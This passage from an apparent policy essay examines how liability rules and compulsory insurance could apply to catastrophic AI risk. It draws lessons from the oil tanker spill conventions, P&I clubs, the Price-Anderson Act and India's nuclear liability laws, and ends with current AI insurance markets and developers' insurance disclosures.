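A developer that moves abroad could avoid most of what Weil wants it to pay. Foreign courts often refuse to enforce punitive damages, and the Hague Judgments Convention allows them to. If the developer in the drug trial had all its assets in a country whose courts refused, the patients might collect the $10 million in compensation, about 0.5 per cent of the judgment, but none of the $2 billion in punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

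A ban from the market, like Judge Fallon's against Taishan, might still persuade the developer to pay $2 billion, but probably not $80 billion.

Near-miss damages also work badly if only one country adopts them. Suppose a model causes equal amounts of compensable harm in ten countries. If only one of them applies Weil's formula, its victims suffer a tenth of the harm and receive a tenth of the $80 billion, so the developer expects to pay $8 billion, although human extinction would kill everyone in all ten countries. The country could award the full $80 billion in its own cases, but if all ten did that, the developer would owe $800 billion. To avoid this, the countries would have to agree on how to divide the $80 billion.

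The developer could also stop selling in the strict country. This would prevent most near misses there, and therefore most punitive awards. Leaving a market removes much of the danger that ordinary accidents pose to the people who live there. But if the model helped someone elsewhere start a pandemic, the disease could still reach the country.

The treaties Weil suggests for enforcing judgments abroad would also have to cover punitive awards, and Weil concedes that even an ordinary enforcement treaty between the United States and China may not be feasible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI pessimist, said that Hanson's version could help if countries enforced it worldwide.

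### Whether insurance before release would help

Compulsory insurance would solve part of this problem, because money to compensate victims would be available before anyone was hurt. A foreign developer would need a policy before it could sell its model in the country. If the insurer had assets there, victims could collect without help from a foreign court. A developer with a riskier model would also pay a higher premium from the start, even if it planned to leave before any lawsuit.

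But the policy would have to cover punitive damages, which some American states, including California and New York, generally do not let insurers pay. Under an ordinary policy in those states, the insurer in the drug trial would owe only the $10 million and would have no reason to charge for the risk of a catastrophe. Weil and Arnold warn of the same result when developers are not liable for the harm they cause. Legislators could allow insurance for near-miss damages, but deterrence would then depend mostly on the premium, because the insurer would pay the penalty.

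The larger difficulty is the amount of cover required. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, which could cover almost nothing beyond that. The LessWrong post *Foom Liability* proposes that the most ambitious AI laboratories worldwide insure themselves for $10 billion to $100 billion. Its author had at first seen Hanson's idea as close to a total ban on developing human-level AI. A requirement near $100 billion might amount to a ban if no insurer would sell the cover and investors would not put up the money.

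In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) accept that insurers cannot yet cover extreme AI catastrophes, and suggest raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors would place their money in a separate company, which would pay it out after a defined disaster. Until then, the developer would pay them a yearly return, at a lower rate if it had a better safety rating. Reti and Weil calculate that five developers each paying $10 million a year could raise about $350 million to $500 million if the return were 10 to 14 per cent. Even the higher figure is less than 1 per cent of $80 billion. A government could require such bonds as a condition of a licence. Victims could collect even if the developer later moved, provided the separate company was within reach of their courts.

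Trout would have the government insure the risk that private companies cannot. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on regular surveys of experts about the chance of various disasters. The surveys would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted, which in theory encourages honesty. Developers would owe the fee even without a near miss. Trout concedes that the government could not pay after an extinction either, so against that risk the fee works as a tax. Developers could avoid the fee by training abroad, unless the government also charged it before letting the model into the country.

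A developer could also avoid Weil's insurance requirement by operating abroad. A government can stop an uninsured developer from selling a model in its market, but a developer in Abu Dhabi that used its model only for its own research would not need to sell it. Weil would require insurance for training too, but a developer could avoid that rule, just as it could avoid a training licence, by training in a country without such a rule.

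## Oil tankers and compulsory insurance at the port

Like AI developers, shipowners can choose a country with lenient rules, because a ship is mainly subject to the law of the country where its owner registers it. But an oil tanker needs spill insurance to enter most of the world's ports, wherever it is registered.

### Why the flag matters less than the port

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run the largest open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners for a fee. Owners use them to save on taxes and crew costs, and sometimes to avoid close supervision. Changing registry is mostly paperwork, and the ship can keep serving the same customers. An AI developer that moves may need new staff, premises and computing power, so switching jurisdictions is much cheaper for a shipowner.

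In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia and owned by a Bermudian company, ran aground off Cornwall. Britain struggled to find assets to claim against until one of the owner's other ships stopped in Singapore, where a lawyer went aboard and served legal papers. In 1969, governments adopted the first convention on liability for tanker spills. A 1992 version with higher liability limits has largely replaced it.

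*Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), published by the IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental funds that compensate spill victims, contains the later text. That text makes the ship's owner strictly liable for pollution in a member country or, generally, within 200 nautical miles of its coast, with a few exceptions such as acts of war and deliberate damage by outsiders. In return, the owner can limit its liability to an amount based on the ship's size, unless it caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result.

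A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance or another guarantee up to the owner's liability limit. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which cannot refuse on the grounds that the owner is bankrupt or broke the terms of the policy. It can refuse if the owner caused the spill through wilful misconduct.

Each member country must check that this cover exists for "any ship, wherever registered, entering or leaving a port in its territory". An owner therefore cannot avoid the insurance requirement at a Dutch port by re-registering its ship in a country that has not joined the convention.

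The convention also deals with two problems that held up the American drywall victims. Other members must enforce a judgment from the country where the spill did its damage, unless the claimant obtained it by fraud or the defendant had no fair chance to respond. Under the Hague Judgments Convention, by contrast, a court deciding whether to enforce a judgment may consider where the defendant acted. Member states that own commercial tankers give up their immunity from these claims, the defence that got Taishan's state-owned parent out of the drywall case.

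### One tanker from registration to port

Suppose a Greek company registers a tanker of 80,000 gross tons in Liberia and sends it to Rotterdam with crude oil. The owner first buys cover from an insurer, which sends the Liberian registry a confirmation known as a blue card. Liberia then issues a certificate that the ship must carry. London P&I Club's *Blue Cards* (1998) describes this procedure and warns owners that they may have to show the certificate when entering a member country's waters. If the ship has no valid cover, the Dutch authorities should not let it trade at Rotterdam.

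If the tanker then spills its oil off the Dutch coast, a fishing business can sue the insurer in a Dutch court without having to find the owner's money or enforce a judgment in Greece or Liberia. The convention sets the limits in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit based on several currencies. The dollar figures below assume one SDR is worth $1.35.

| Who pays | Total available for one spill, including the rows above |
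|---|---|
| The owner or its insurer | 51.8 million SDR ($70m) |
| The 1992 Fund | 203 million SDR ($274m) |
| The Supplementary Fund, which countries can choose to join | 750 million SDR ($1.01bn) |

Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay for both funds, so the oil trade covers much of the damage above the owner's limit. By 2025 the funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid out about $1 billion.

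The system depends on the country that issues the certificate to check the insurer. Dutch officials must accept Liberia's certificate as if it were their own. If they doubt that the insurer could pay, they can ask to consult Liberia, but the convention gives them no express right to reject the certificate.

### The shipowners' own insurers

Most owners get their cover from protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by the shipowners they insure. The twelve clubs of the International Group cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermudian newspaper. Their policies also cover injuries and damage to cargo.

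Each club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, and the clubs share the next $90 million. Above $100 million they rely mainly on reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. For 2026/27 the main programme reaches $2.35 billion, and another $1 billion above it brings the total to $3.35 billion for one event, according to UK P&I Club's *Circular 22.25*. The clubs limit cover for oil pollution to $1 billion. The full $3.35 billion is about a sixth of the $20 billion that Trout estimates commercial insurers could offer one AI company.

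One accident can use up most of it. In 2024 the container ship *Dali* destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, and the insurance broker Gallagher (2026) expects the claims to exceed the $2.8 billion that the clubs have set aside.

Because members pay for one another's accidents, they have reason to keep out careless owners. Clubs inspect ships, require repairs, charge more to owners with bad claims records and refuse to cover some of them. A refusal is a serious threat when a ship cannot enter a port without insurance. But some of the price has little to do with care. Steamship Mutual, one of the clubs, lists a 2026 reinsurance charge of about 58 cents per gross ton for tankers carrying crude and other heavy oils. The tanker in the example would pay about $46,000 a year for this charge, regardless of how good its crew was.

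It is hard to tell how much safer the clubs have made shipping. By the tanker industry's own count, large spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to around two a year in the 2010s. But governments also began coordinating port inspections in the 1980s and phasing in double hulls in the 1990s, and navigation improved. The clubs insured most tankers throughout, so there was no similar group of uninsured ships to compare them with. Comparing club ships with others today would not isolate the clubs' effect either, because the clubs turn away some of the worst ships. The conventions are therefore better evidence that compulsory insurance can get victims paid than that it prevents accidents.

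### The American certificates and the trade that did not stop

The United States stayed out of the 1992 convention and wrote a stricter law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a large tanker's owner was liable for up to $1,200 per gross ton, or $96 million for the tanker in the example. The limit did not apply if the owner had been grossly negligent, broken a safety rule or failed to cooperate with the clean-up. States could also add liability of their own. To enter American waters, a tanker needed a Coast Guard certificate showing that someone had guaranteed payment up to the federal limit.

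The clubs refused to give these guarantees, although they had given similar ones under earlier American law since 1970. They objected to letting victims sue them directly without the defences in their policies, and feared that their own liability might be unlimited. The Coast Guard replied that Congress had capped a guarantor's liability at the amount of the guarantee. The clubs were not persuaded, and in December 1994 one of them told its members that its board still opposed becoming a guarantor (West P&I's *OPA 90* (1994)).

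Another insurer complained that, under the guarantee, an owner could describe an oil barge as a deck barge, pay a premium of $100 or $200, and leave the insurer owing $10 million when the barge broke in half. The Coast Guard had ruled out the owner's fraud as a defence so that victims would not suffer for it.

Shipping interests warned that trade with the United States would stop without the clubs, an outcome both sides called the "train wreck". Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule* (1994) reported that one congressman had heard from a constituent that insurance could cost $1 million a voyage. The Coast Guard expected other guarantors to appear. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, doubted that owners would abandon a country that accounted for about a third of the world's seaborne oil trade.

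Two new companies, Shoreline and Firstline, offered guarantees from Bermuda. A third scheme, OPAClub, merged into Shoreline about two weeks before the deadline because shipowners could not or would not provide the bank credit it required (Garfield, 1994, *Letters of credit sunk OPAClub*). Oil shipments continued after the rule took effect for tankers on 28 December 1994.

Eighteen months later, Chris Horrocks of the International Chamber of Shipping told Congress that there had been "no train wreck" and, as far as he knew, no disruption. *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility* (1997), the transcript of that House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure hearing, puts the certificates' cost at about $60 million to $70 million a year, compared with the Coast Guard's worst-case estimate of $450 million. A few companies still refused to carry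 heavy oils to the United States.

The United States kept its trade, which is useful evidence against predictions that AI developers would leave a large market rather than buy insurance. But the new insurers had an advantage that an AI insurer would lack, because they required their customers to have club cover as well, and the clubs went on paying for spills. A manager who had handled many spill responses told the hearing that he knew of none that the new insurers had helped to fund. Horrocks and others doubted that the new insurers could survive a major spill, which those companies had not yet faced.

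The rule also favoured large companies, which could insure themselves if they had enough assets in the United States, within reach of American courts. OMI Petrolink, a $50 million company that moved oil from large tankers to smaller ones, paid more than $1 million for certificates in 1995, while a larger foreign-owned competitor insured itself. An AI insurance rule could similarly cost a start-up much more, relative to its size, than it would cost Google.

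### Tankers outside the system

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments barred their companies from insuring Russian oil cargoes sold above a set price. Much of that oil moved to a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and weak, unknown or false insurance. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) gives an estimate of about 1,000 ships, or 15 to 20 per cent of the world's tankers. So the clubs' share of tankers is smaller than their 90 per cent share of all shipping.

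On 30 June 2026 one of these ships, the 25-year-old *Caroline Bezengi*, ran aground off Oman on its way from Russia to India. It was carrying about 800,000 barrels of oil, some of which had reached the mainland by 12 August. FleetLeaks reports that the registered owner had already dissolved and that the clean-up was estimated to cost $200 million to $500 million. No recognised Western insurer covered the ship. In August Oman was paying most of the cost itself, according to *A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast* (Sellers, 2026).

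AlfaStrakhovanie, a Russian insurer under sanctions, later turned out to be involved in the salvage. The salvage company reportedly needed a waiver before starting work (Sellers, 2026, *A sanctioned Russian insurer has quietly emerged behind the salvage*). Sanctions can therefore make an insurer difficult to deal with even when one exists.

Better insurance might not have helped Oman. The ship had reported trouble off Yemen on 8 June after what seemed to be an explosion, and the IOPC Funds declined to pay because they were treating the incident as an "act of war" (MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline*, 2026). The convention gives owners and their insurers the same defence, so an insurer might also have refused to pay. Oman also could not check the ship's insurance certificate at a port because the ship was only passing.

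In December 2024 Britain and several Nordic and Baltic countries agreed to ask suspicious tankers for proof of insurance as they sailed by. A ship could ignore the request, though it risked sanctions. By 2026 governments were sending troops aboard, and in the first half of that year authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in European or British waters. A ship that falsely claims a country's flag has no government to protect it, and other countries can stop and inspect it.

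The number of shadow-fleet ships flying false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026, according to a research group's figures in FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026). The maritime data company Windward then found none loading Russian oil for two months. False registration remains common across shipping. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had identified 587 ships under false flags by December (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*).

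Russia responded by moving tankers to its own registry, and a large group of tankers carrying its oil passed through the English Channel on 19 and 20 September (Robert Lansing Institute's *Russian Flag as a Shield*, 2026). A genuine Russian flag makes a ship easier to identify than a false flag, which lets the owner hide from every government. But it also gives the owner Russia's protection, and victims won't necessarily find it easier to collect compensation. Russia belongs to the convention, so it can certify a Russian insurer's policy, and other members are supposed to accept the certificate. Victims would then depend on that insurer and, if it refused to pay, on Russian courts.

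Western governments created part of this gap. They withheld good insurance to limit Russia's income, which encouraged tanker owners to find insurance that victims cannot rely on. If a government used AI insurance to enforce export controls, it could encourage foreign developers to do the same.

### Which checkpoint could stop an uninsured model

A port works as a checkpoint because a tanker has to stop there to sell its oil. A ship is also easy to identify, and its size roughly indicates how much it could spill. An AI model, however, can serve customers from a data centre abroad, and its developer can replace it with a new version overnight. Once someone has published a model for download, there may be thousands of copies with no registered owner.

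It is also harder to decide how much insurance a model should have. The nearest equivalent to a ship's tonnage is the computing power used in training, which SB 1047 used to select the models it covered. But computing power is a poor guide to damage, as Governor Newsom argued when he vetoed the bill.

A government could still require other companies to ask for a certificate before they deal with a developer.

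| Checkpoint | What it could block | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Training and services on rented computers | Developers with their own data centres, foreign clouds, and models that run on a user's own computer |
| App stores | Phone apps from uninsured developers | Websites and direct connections between companies' software |
| Payment companies | Paid subscriptions, including those from abroad | Free models, cryptocurrency and payments through resellers |
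| Large customers | Sales to banks, hospitals and government agencies | Consumer services, private research and criminal use |

Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to a port, because many developers depend on a few large providers. A provider could check for insurance before a training run as well as before release, so the requirement would also apply to a developer that never sells its model. Google develops models and runs its own cloud service, so it would be checking itself. A developer in Abu Dhabi could use a local data centre, so a German rule would reach it only if the Emirati government adopted the same rule or the developer wanted German customers.

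If a German court or regulator could order card networks to stop payments to uninsured developers, a foreign developer without insurance would lose much of its consumer income even if its website stayed online. App stores could add some pressure, but a developer would lose little by sending users to its website instead.

Large customers are the easiest place to start, since businesses often ask their suppliers for proof of insurance. A government could begin with its own purchases. But a customer such as a bank would mainly want cover for its own losses, and might accept a policy that paid nothing to anyone else. The rule would have to require cover for third parties and let them claim directly from the insurer, as the oil convention does.

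For a downloaded model, it may make more sense to require the certificate from whoever runs it commercially. The oil convention similarly makes the ship's owner responsible rather than its builder. A French company that ran a free Chinese model would then need insurance, and its insurer would have a reason to ask how well the model had been tested. The rule would do little about a criminal or hobbyist who ran a copy at home.

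A paper certificate would also be easy to forge. Cloud and payment companies could instead check an online register that insurers kept up to date. Regulators could approve only insurers with assets in the country. The law could also require insurers to give three months' notice before cancelling, as it does for tankers, which would leave time to find new cover or shut the service down.

None of these checks would protect the German factory from an agent that a customer elsewhere started on a server in Abu Dhabi. Like the *Caroline Bezengi* off Oman, the agent could cause damage without passing a check in the victim's country. The factory's owner would benefit from an insurance rule only if the server's country or the customer's country also had one.

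## Nuclear power in the United States and India

A finished nuclear plant cannot move abroad, but the companies that design and equip reactors can refuse to supply one. In the 1950s American suppliers were unwilling to enter the business until Congress limited what an accident could cost them. India, by contrast, let plant operators recover damages from their suppliers in 2010, then removed most of that right in 2025.

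### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. A serious accident was unlikely, but the claims could have bankrupted an electricity company and its suppliers. Insurers had no record of past accidents to base prices on. They pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover, four times the most they had ever offered another American industry but still far less than the possible damage. Power companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of nuclear power without some limit on liability, according to a draft government report in Christopher Hanson's *Response Sheet* (2021). Hanson chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that year.

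The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the next $500 million.

The act also relies on channelling, which means placing all liability for an accident on one party, here the plant's operator. American law does this through insurance. The operator's policy covers anyone who turns out to be liable, including the reactor's designer, so victims can claim from the operator. Insurers like this because every supplier would otherwise want its own policy. One accident could then trigger many policies at once, so insurers would have to offer less cover on each.

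In return, since 1966 victims have not had to prove that anyone was careless if the NRC classes the accident as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. They still have to prove their loss and its cause.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with a charge on the operator of every large reactor, due only if an accident exhausts the damaged plant's own insurance. The charge was at first up to $5 million per reactor, so when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in 1982, it could raise $400 million. That sum and $160 million of insurance together reached the $560 million cap, and the government no longer had to cover large reactors. Congress has since raised the charge, and the cap has risen with it.

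### A $5 billion accident

Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of 95 reactors share the remaining cost, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 per cent surcharge if the money still falls short. The table applies these limits to an accident costing $5 billion and to one costing $56.8 billion, the highest off-site cost that plant owners estimated in their risk studies.

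| Who pays | Most they can owe | $5bn accident | $56.8bn accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Operators of all 95 reactors | $15.0bn | $4.5bn | $15.0bn |
| The same operators, through the surcharge | $0.75bn | Nothing | $0.75bn |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | No limit | Nothing | $40.5bn |

In the smaller accident, operators would owe about $47 million for each reactor. A company with ten reactors would pay $474 million for an accident at another company's plant. The law limits how much a company can owe in one year, so full payment would take two or three years. In the larger accident, victims would depend on Congress for most of their compensation. Congress has promised to consider further help but has not committed to any sum. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage.

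The only American accident to seriously test the system came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million, with $42 million going to compensation and $29 million to expenses. This was about half of the insurance available, so other operators did not have to contribute.

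Cleaning up the damaged plant cost about $973 million, so the owners had far more to lose from damage to their own property than from their neighbours' claims. AI developers have less of this incentive to prevent accidents, because a model can wreck someone else's factory without damaging the developer's data centres.

### What the nuclear insurers did

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that insurers also made nuclear power safer. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes all the liability policies, sends engineers to inspect plants and gives operators its reports and recommendations. It has no competitor for this cover, so it need not worry that a rival will copy its research or that a demanding inspection will drive a customer away.

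A second insurer, owned by the operators, covers damage to the plants themselves. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which does its own inspections. When one electricity company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

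The insurers also seem to have judged the risk well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate, as Trout reports in later work on when insurance reduces harm. A poor inspection result can also add a surcharge to the premium.

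The size of that effect is uncertain. A reactor's size and location usually influence the premium most, and an operator can do little about either once the plant is running. Insurers set aside about three-quarters of each premium and return part of it ten years later if claims across the industry have been low. In 2018 they returned 92 per cent of what they had set aside in 2008. These refunds give every operator a small stake in the others' safety. But the NRC regulated the same plants throughout, so it is hard to tell how many accidents the insurers prevented.

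### Trout's design for AI

Trout wants to apply the nuclear system to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A law might define them by the cost of the damage, the way the model failed, or the involvement of critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for these events, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Their liability would be exclusive, so victims could not claim from anyone else. Weil, by contrast, wants uncapped liability with punitive damages.

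Critics usually object that a cap amounts to a subsidy. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that limiting liability does not limit the harm an accident can do. Someone else has to bear the losses above the cap. If a reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing the $56.8 billion accident in the table, the expected loss above the cap is about $405,000 a year, and the operator pays nothing for it. By comparison, the average insurance premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

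Trout replies that every company's liability already has a limit, because a bankrupt company cannot pay. If the law sets the cap well above what developers could pay on their own and requires them to carry insurance, victims can collect more than they could under unlimited liability. Trout also thinks that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would only make developers do less, without making them more careful.

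The reply works for a small developer, but a $200 billion cap would remove $100 billion of potential losses for a company with $300 billion in assets. Doing less may also be the right response to a risk that large. Compensating victims is also different from deterring carelessness. After a $5 billion accident, the careless operator would owe the same $47 million per reactor as every careful one.

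The nuclear system's charge on all reactors would also work less well for companies that can move. It depends on operators paying after an accident, and American operators cannot take their plants elsewhere. Five frontier developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise the same $15 billion, and one with few assets in the country could refuse. Developers would therefore have to put the money up in advance.

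Exclusive liability has a similar weakness. A nuclear operator is always in the country where its plant stands, but an AI developer may be outside the country where its model causes harm. The EU's product liability directive lets someone injured in France claim from the French company that built its app on a foreign model. Under Trout's design, that person could claim only from the foreign developer. If neither the developer nor its insurer had assets in France, the victim might be worse off than under the directive.

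### India's 2010 law

India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 resembled the American system in many ways. It made the operator liable without fault, required it to carry insurance and capped its liability at 15 billion rupees, or about $167 million at 90 rupees to the dollar. But unlike American law, section 17(b) let an operator that had paid victims recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident.

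Many Indians wanted foreign suppliers to be accountable because of the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. The plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, settled for $470 million. Section 17(b) also had a good economic argument behind it, because a reactor's designer knows more about its weaknesses than the operator does, and channelling lets a careless designer avoid paying for the damage they cause.

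Suppliers saw the liability as open-ended, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls this a key factor in foreign reactor companies' reluctance to enter India. The French company Areva, and later EDF, planned six reactors at Jaitapur, and the American company Westinghouse planned six at Kovvada. Neither project had started construction when India changed the law.

Westinghouse and Areva would have struggled to build in India under any liability law. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017 after huge cost overruns on reactors in the United States. Areva's first reactor of the type planned for Jaitapur, which it built in Finland, opened more than a decade late. Section 17(b) also did not keep every foreign supplier out. Russia's state-owned nuclear company agreed in 2014 to supply two more reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India, and construction began in 2017, though a state-owned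 company can take risks that private shareholders would not accept.

American experience also suggests that limiting liability is not enough to get reactors built. The number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020, even though the Price-Anderson Act protected suppliers throughout that period. The draft report in Hanson's *Response Sheet* attributes early closures to cheap natural gas, incentives for renewable energy and limits on the electricity grid. India's law probably deterred private suppliers, but nobody can tell how many reactors they would have built without it.

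### The 2025 change

In December 2025 India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which replaces the 2010 law and ends the government's monopoly on nuclear power generation (Sharma, 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). Under section 16, an operator can recover from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it or someone intended to cause the damage (Energetica India, *India's SHANTI Act*). A supplier that sells a defective part by mistake can therefore avoid paying by refusing such a clause.

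The act also changes the limit on operators' liability, which now runs from 1 billion to 30 billion rupees depending on the plant's capacity, according to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian organisation that analyses bills. The new limit is twice the old one for the largest plants and a fifteenth of it for those in the lowest band. The government covers damage above the operator's limit, up to a total of 300 million special drawing rights, or about $405 million at the rate used above for oil spills. Unless the government raised that ceiling, which it can do, a $5 billion accident would leave about $4.6 billion with no cover from the operator or the government, whereas the American system would cover the full $5 billion.

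India's SHANTI Act is too new to have shown results. *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework* (Oak and Budhwar, 2026) says the law came into force when the president approved it on 20 December 2025, but a legal analysis on Mondaq treats it as still awaiting commencement. The government told parliament in July 2026 that it had granted no private licences because the detailed rules were unfinished (webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted as SHANTI Act rules*, 2026).

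India published draft rules in August that would require operators to hold insurance or other financial security and would have experts review the liability limits every five years (The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026)). American nuclear companies were preparing comments on liability and licensing for the September deadline (Mehta's *US Nuclear Industry Readies Detailed Submission On India's SHANTI Rules* (2026)). If foreign suppliers now come to India, it will be hard to credit the liability change alone, because the same act also opened the industry to private companies.

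### Withholding AI from a country

Private reactor suppliers avoided India's liability law by withholding reactors that India wanted, which did not require them to move or break any rule. After 15 years, the government removed most of the liability they objected to. American companies had used similar pressure in the 1950s, and Congress gave in before the industry had properly started. In both cases, the companies had few or no reactor sales in the country to lose.

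A frontier developer could probably do the same to a small country. If it earned $20 million a year there and a new liability law added $30 million a year to its expected payments, it would do better to leave. It might even leave a country where it could still make a profit, to discourage larger countries from copying the law.

Technology companies have already tried this. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week, until the government agreed to amend a bill that would have made it pay publishers. But the tactic can fail. Facebook's owner, Meta, began blocking news in Canada in 2023 over a similar law, which was still in force two years later.

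The same threat is much less credible against the United States or the EU, where developers already earn large revenues. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. A developer that left would also lose customers to any rival willing to accept the law, much as Russia kept selling reactors to India.

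A developer could more plausibly keep selling its existing products in a large market and withhold only a new one, such as an agent that can act without supervision. It would lose little current income, and businesses that wanted the agent would complain to their own government. If only one developer had such a system and the armed forces wanted it too, Congress might again decide that getting the technology justified limiting liability. Congress would be in a stronger position if several developers had similar systems, because the pressure would work only if all of them withheld theirs.

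A small country that lost access to the leading models could use one that anyone can download for free, but its liability law would have little power over that model's developer.

A country could exempt foreign developers and instead make the local companies that run their models liable and require them to carry insurance, much as India's new law does with nuclear operators. Victims could then claim from a local company, but developers would have less reason to make their models safer.

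## Insurance for frontier AI developers

A country can require local companies that run AI models to carry insurance only if those companies can buy it. In 2026 this was getting harder in the United States, where insurers were removing AI from ordinary business policies, though specialist firms were selling separate cover. The companies that train frontier models could buy some insurance, but far less than they might one day owe.

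### Businesses that use AI

Business insurance policies traditionally did not mention AI. If a restaurant's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a dish contained no nuts, the restaurant could expect its general liability policy to cover any resulting injury, as it would if a waiter had made the mistake. Insurers had never charged for this risk, and some began to exclude it.

ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest one removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images or code. With this exclusion in its policy, the restaurant would have to compensate the customer itself. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any "actual or alleged use, deployment,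 or development" of AI, so it could affect a company whose managers merely relied on an AI forecast.

These exclusions could also hurt people outside the company. Suppose the customer who started the agent in the factory example was a small American business. If its policy had the ISO exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for the wrecked machines, and the business might have too little money to pay for them itself.

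State regulators usually review policy wording before insurers can use it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in September 2026, cites a news report that these regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI damage. Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, so this figure does not show how many businesses have lost cover.

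CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI use in America, because many businesses will not do what they cannot insure. It criticises insurers for withdrawing from AI risks instead of setting standards for covering them. The argument is strongest for companies whose lenders or customers demand proof of insurance. Other businesses often take uninsured risks, and many would probably keep using AI without cover.

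Some insurers set standards. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. For example, if a company guarantees a hospital that its system reads scans with 95 per cent accuracy and the accuracy falls to 85 per cent, the insurer pays what the company owes under the guarantee. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, sells policies that also cover legal claims over AI mistakes, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular tests.

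All three can examine one product that does a known job, whereas a frontier model does thousands of jobs for millions of customers, and its developer may replace it within months.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

Developers rarely publish details of their insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. OpenAI bought it through the insurance broker Aon, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of the report. Semafor noted that sources disagreed about the amount, so the figure may have been lower. Even $300 million would be only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors for copying their books.

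Anthropic had to reveal more when it offered shares to the public. On 26 October it filed a draft prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the American securities regulator. Anthropic warned in it that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover such an incident.

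Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus because shareholders can sue them over any they omit. The warning is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe, but what it says about an insurance shortage is more credible because brokers describe the same shortage.

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses with no upper limit. AI developers commonly promise to protect business customers from copyright claims over a model's output. If a court ruled that one model's output infringed copyright, thousands of customers might claim under the same promise at once.

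Sellers also reports that insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, leaving the company to pay part of it. A federal judge approved the settlement in July 2026 (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*).

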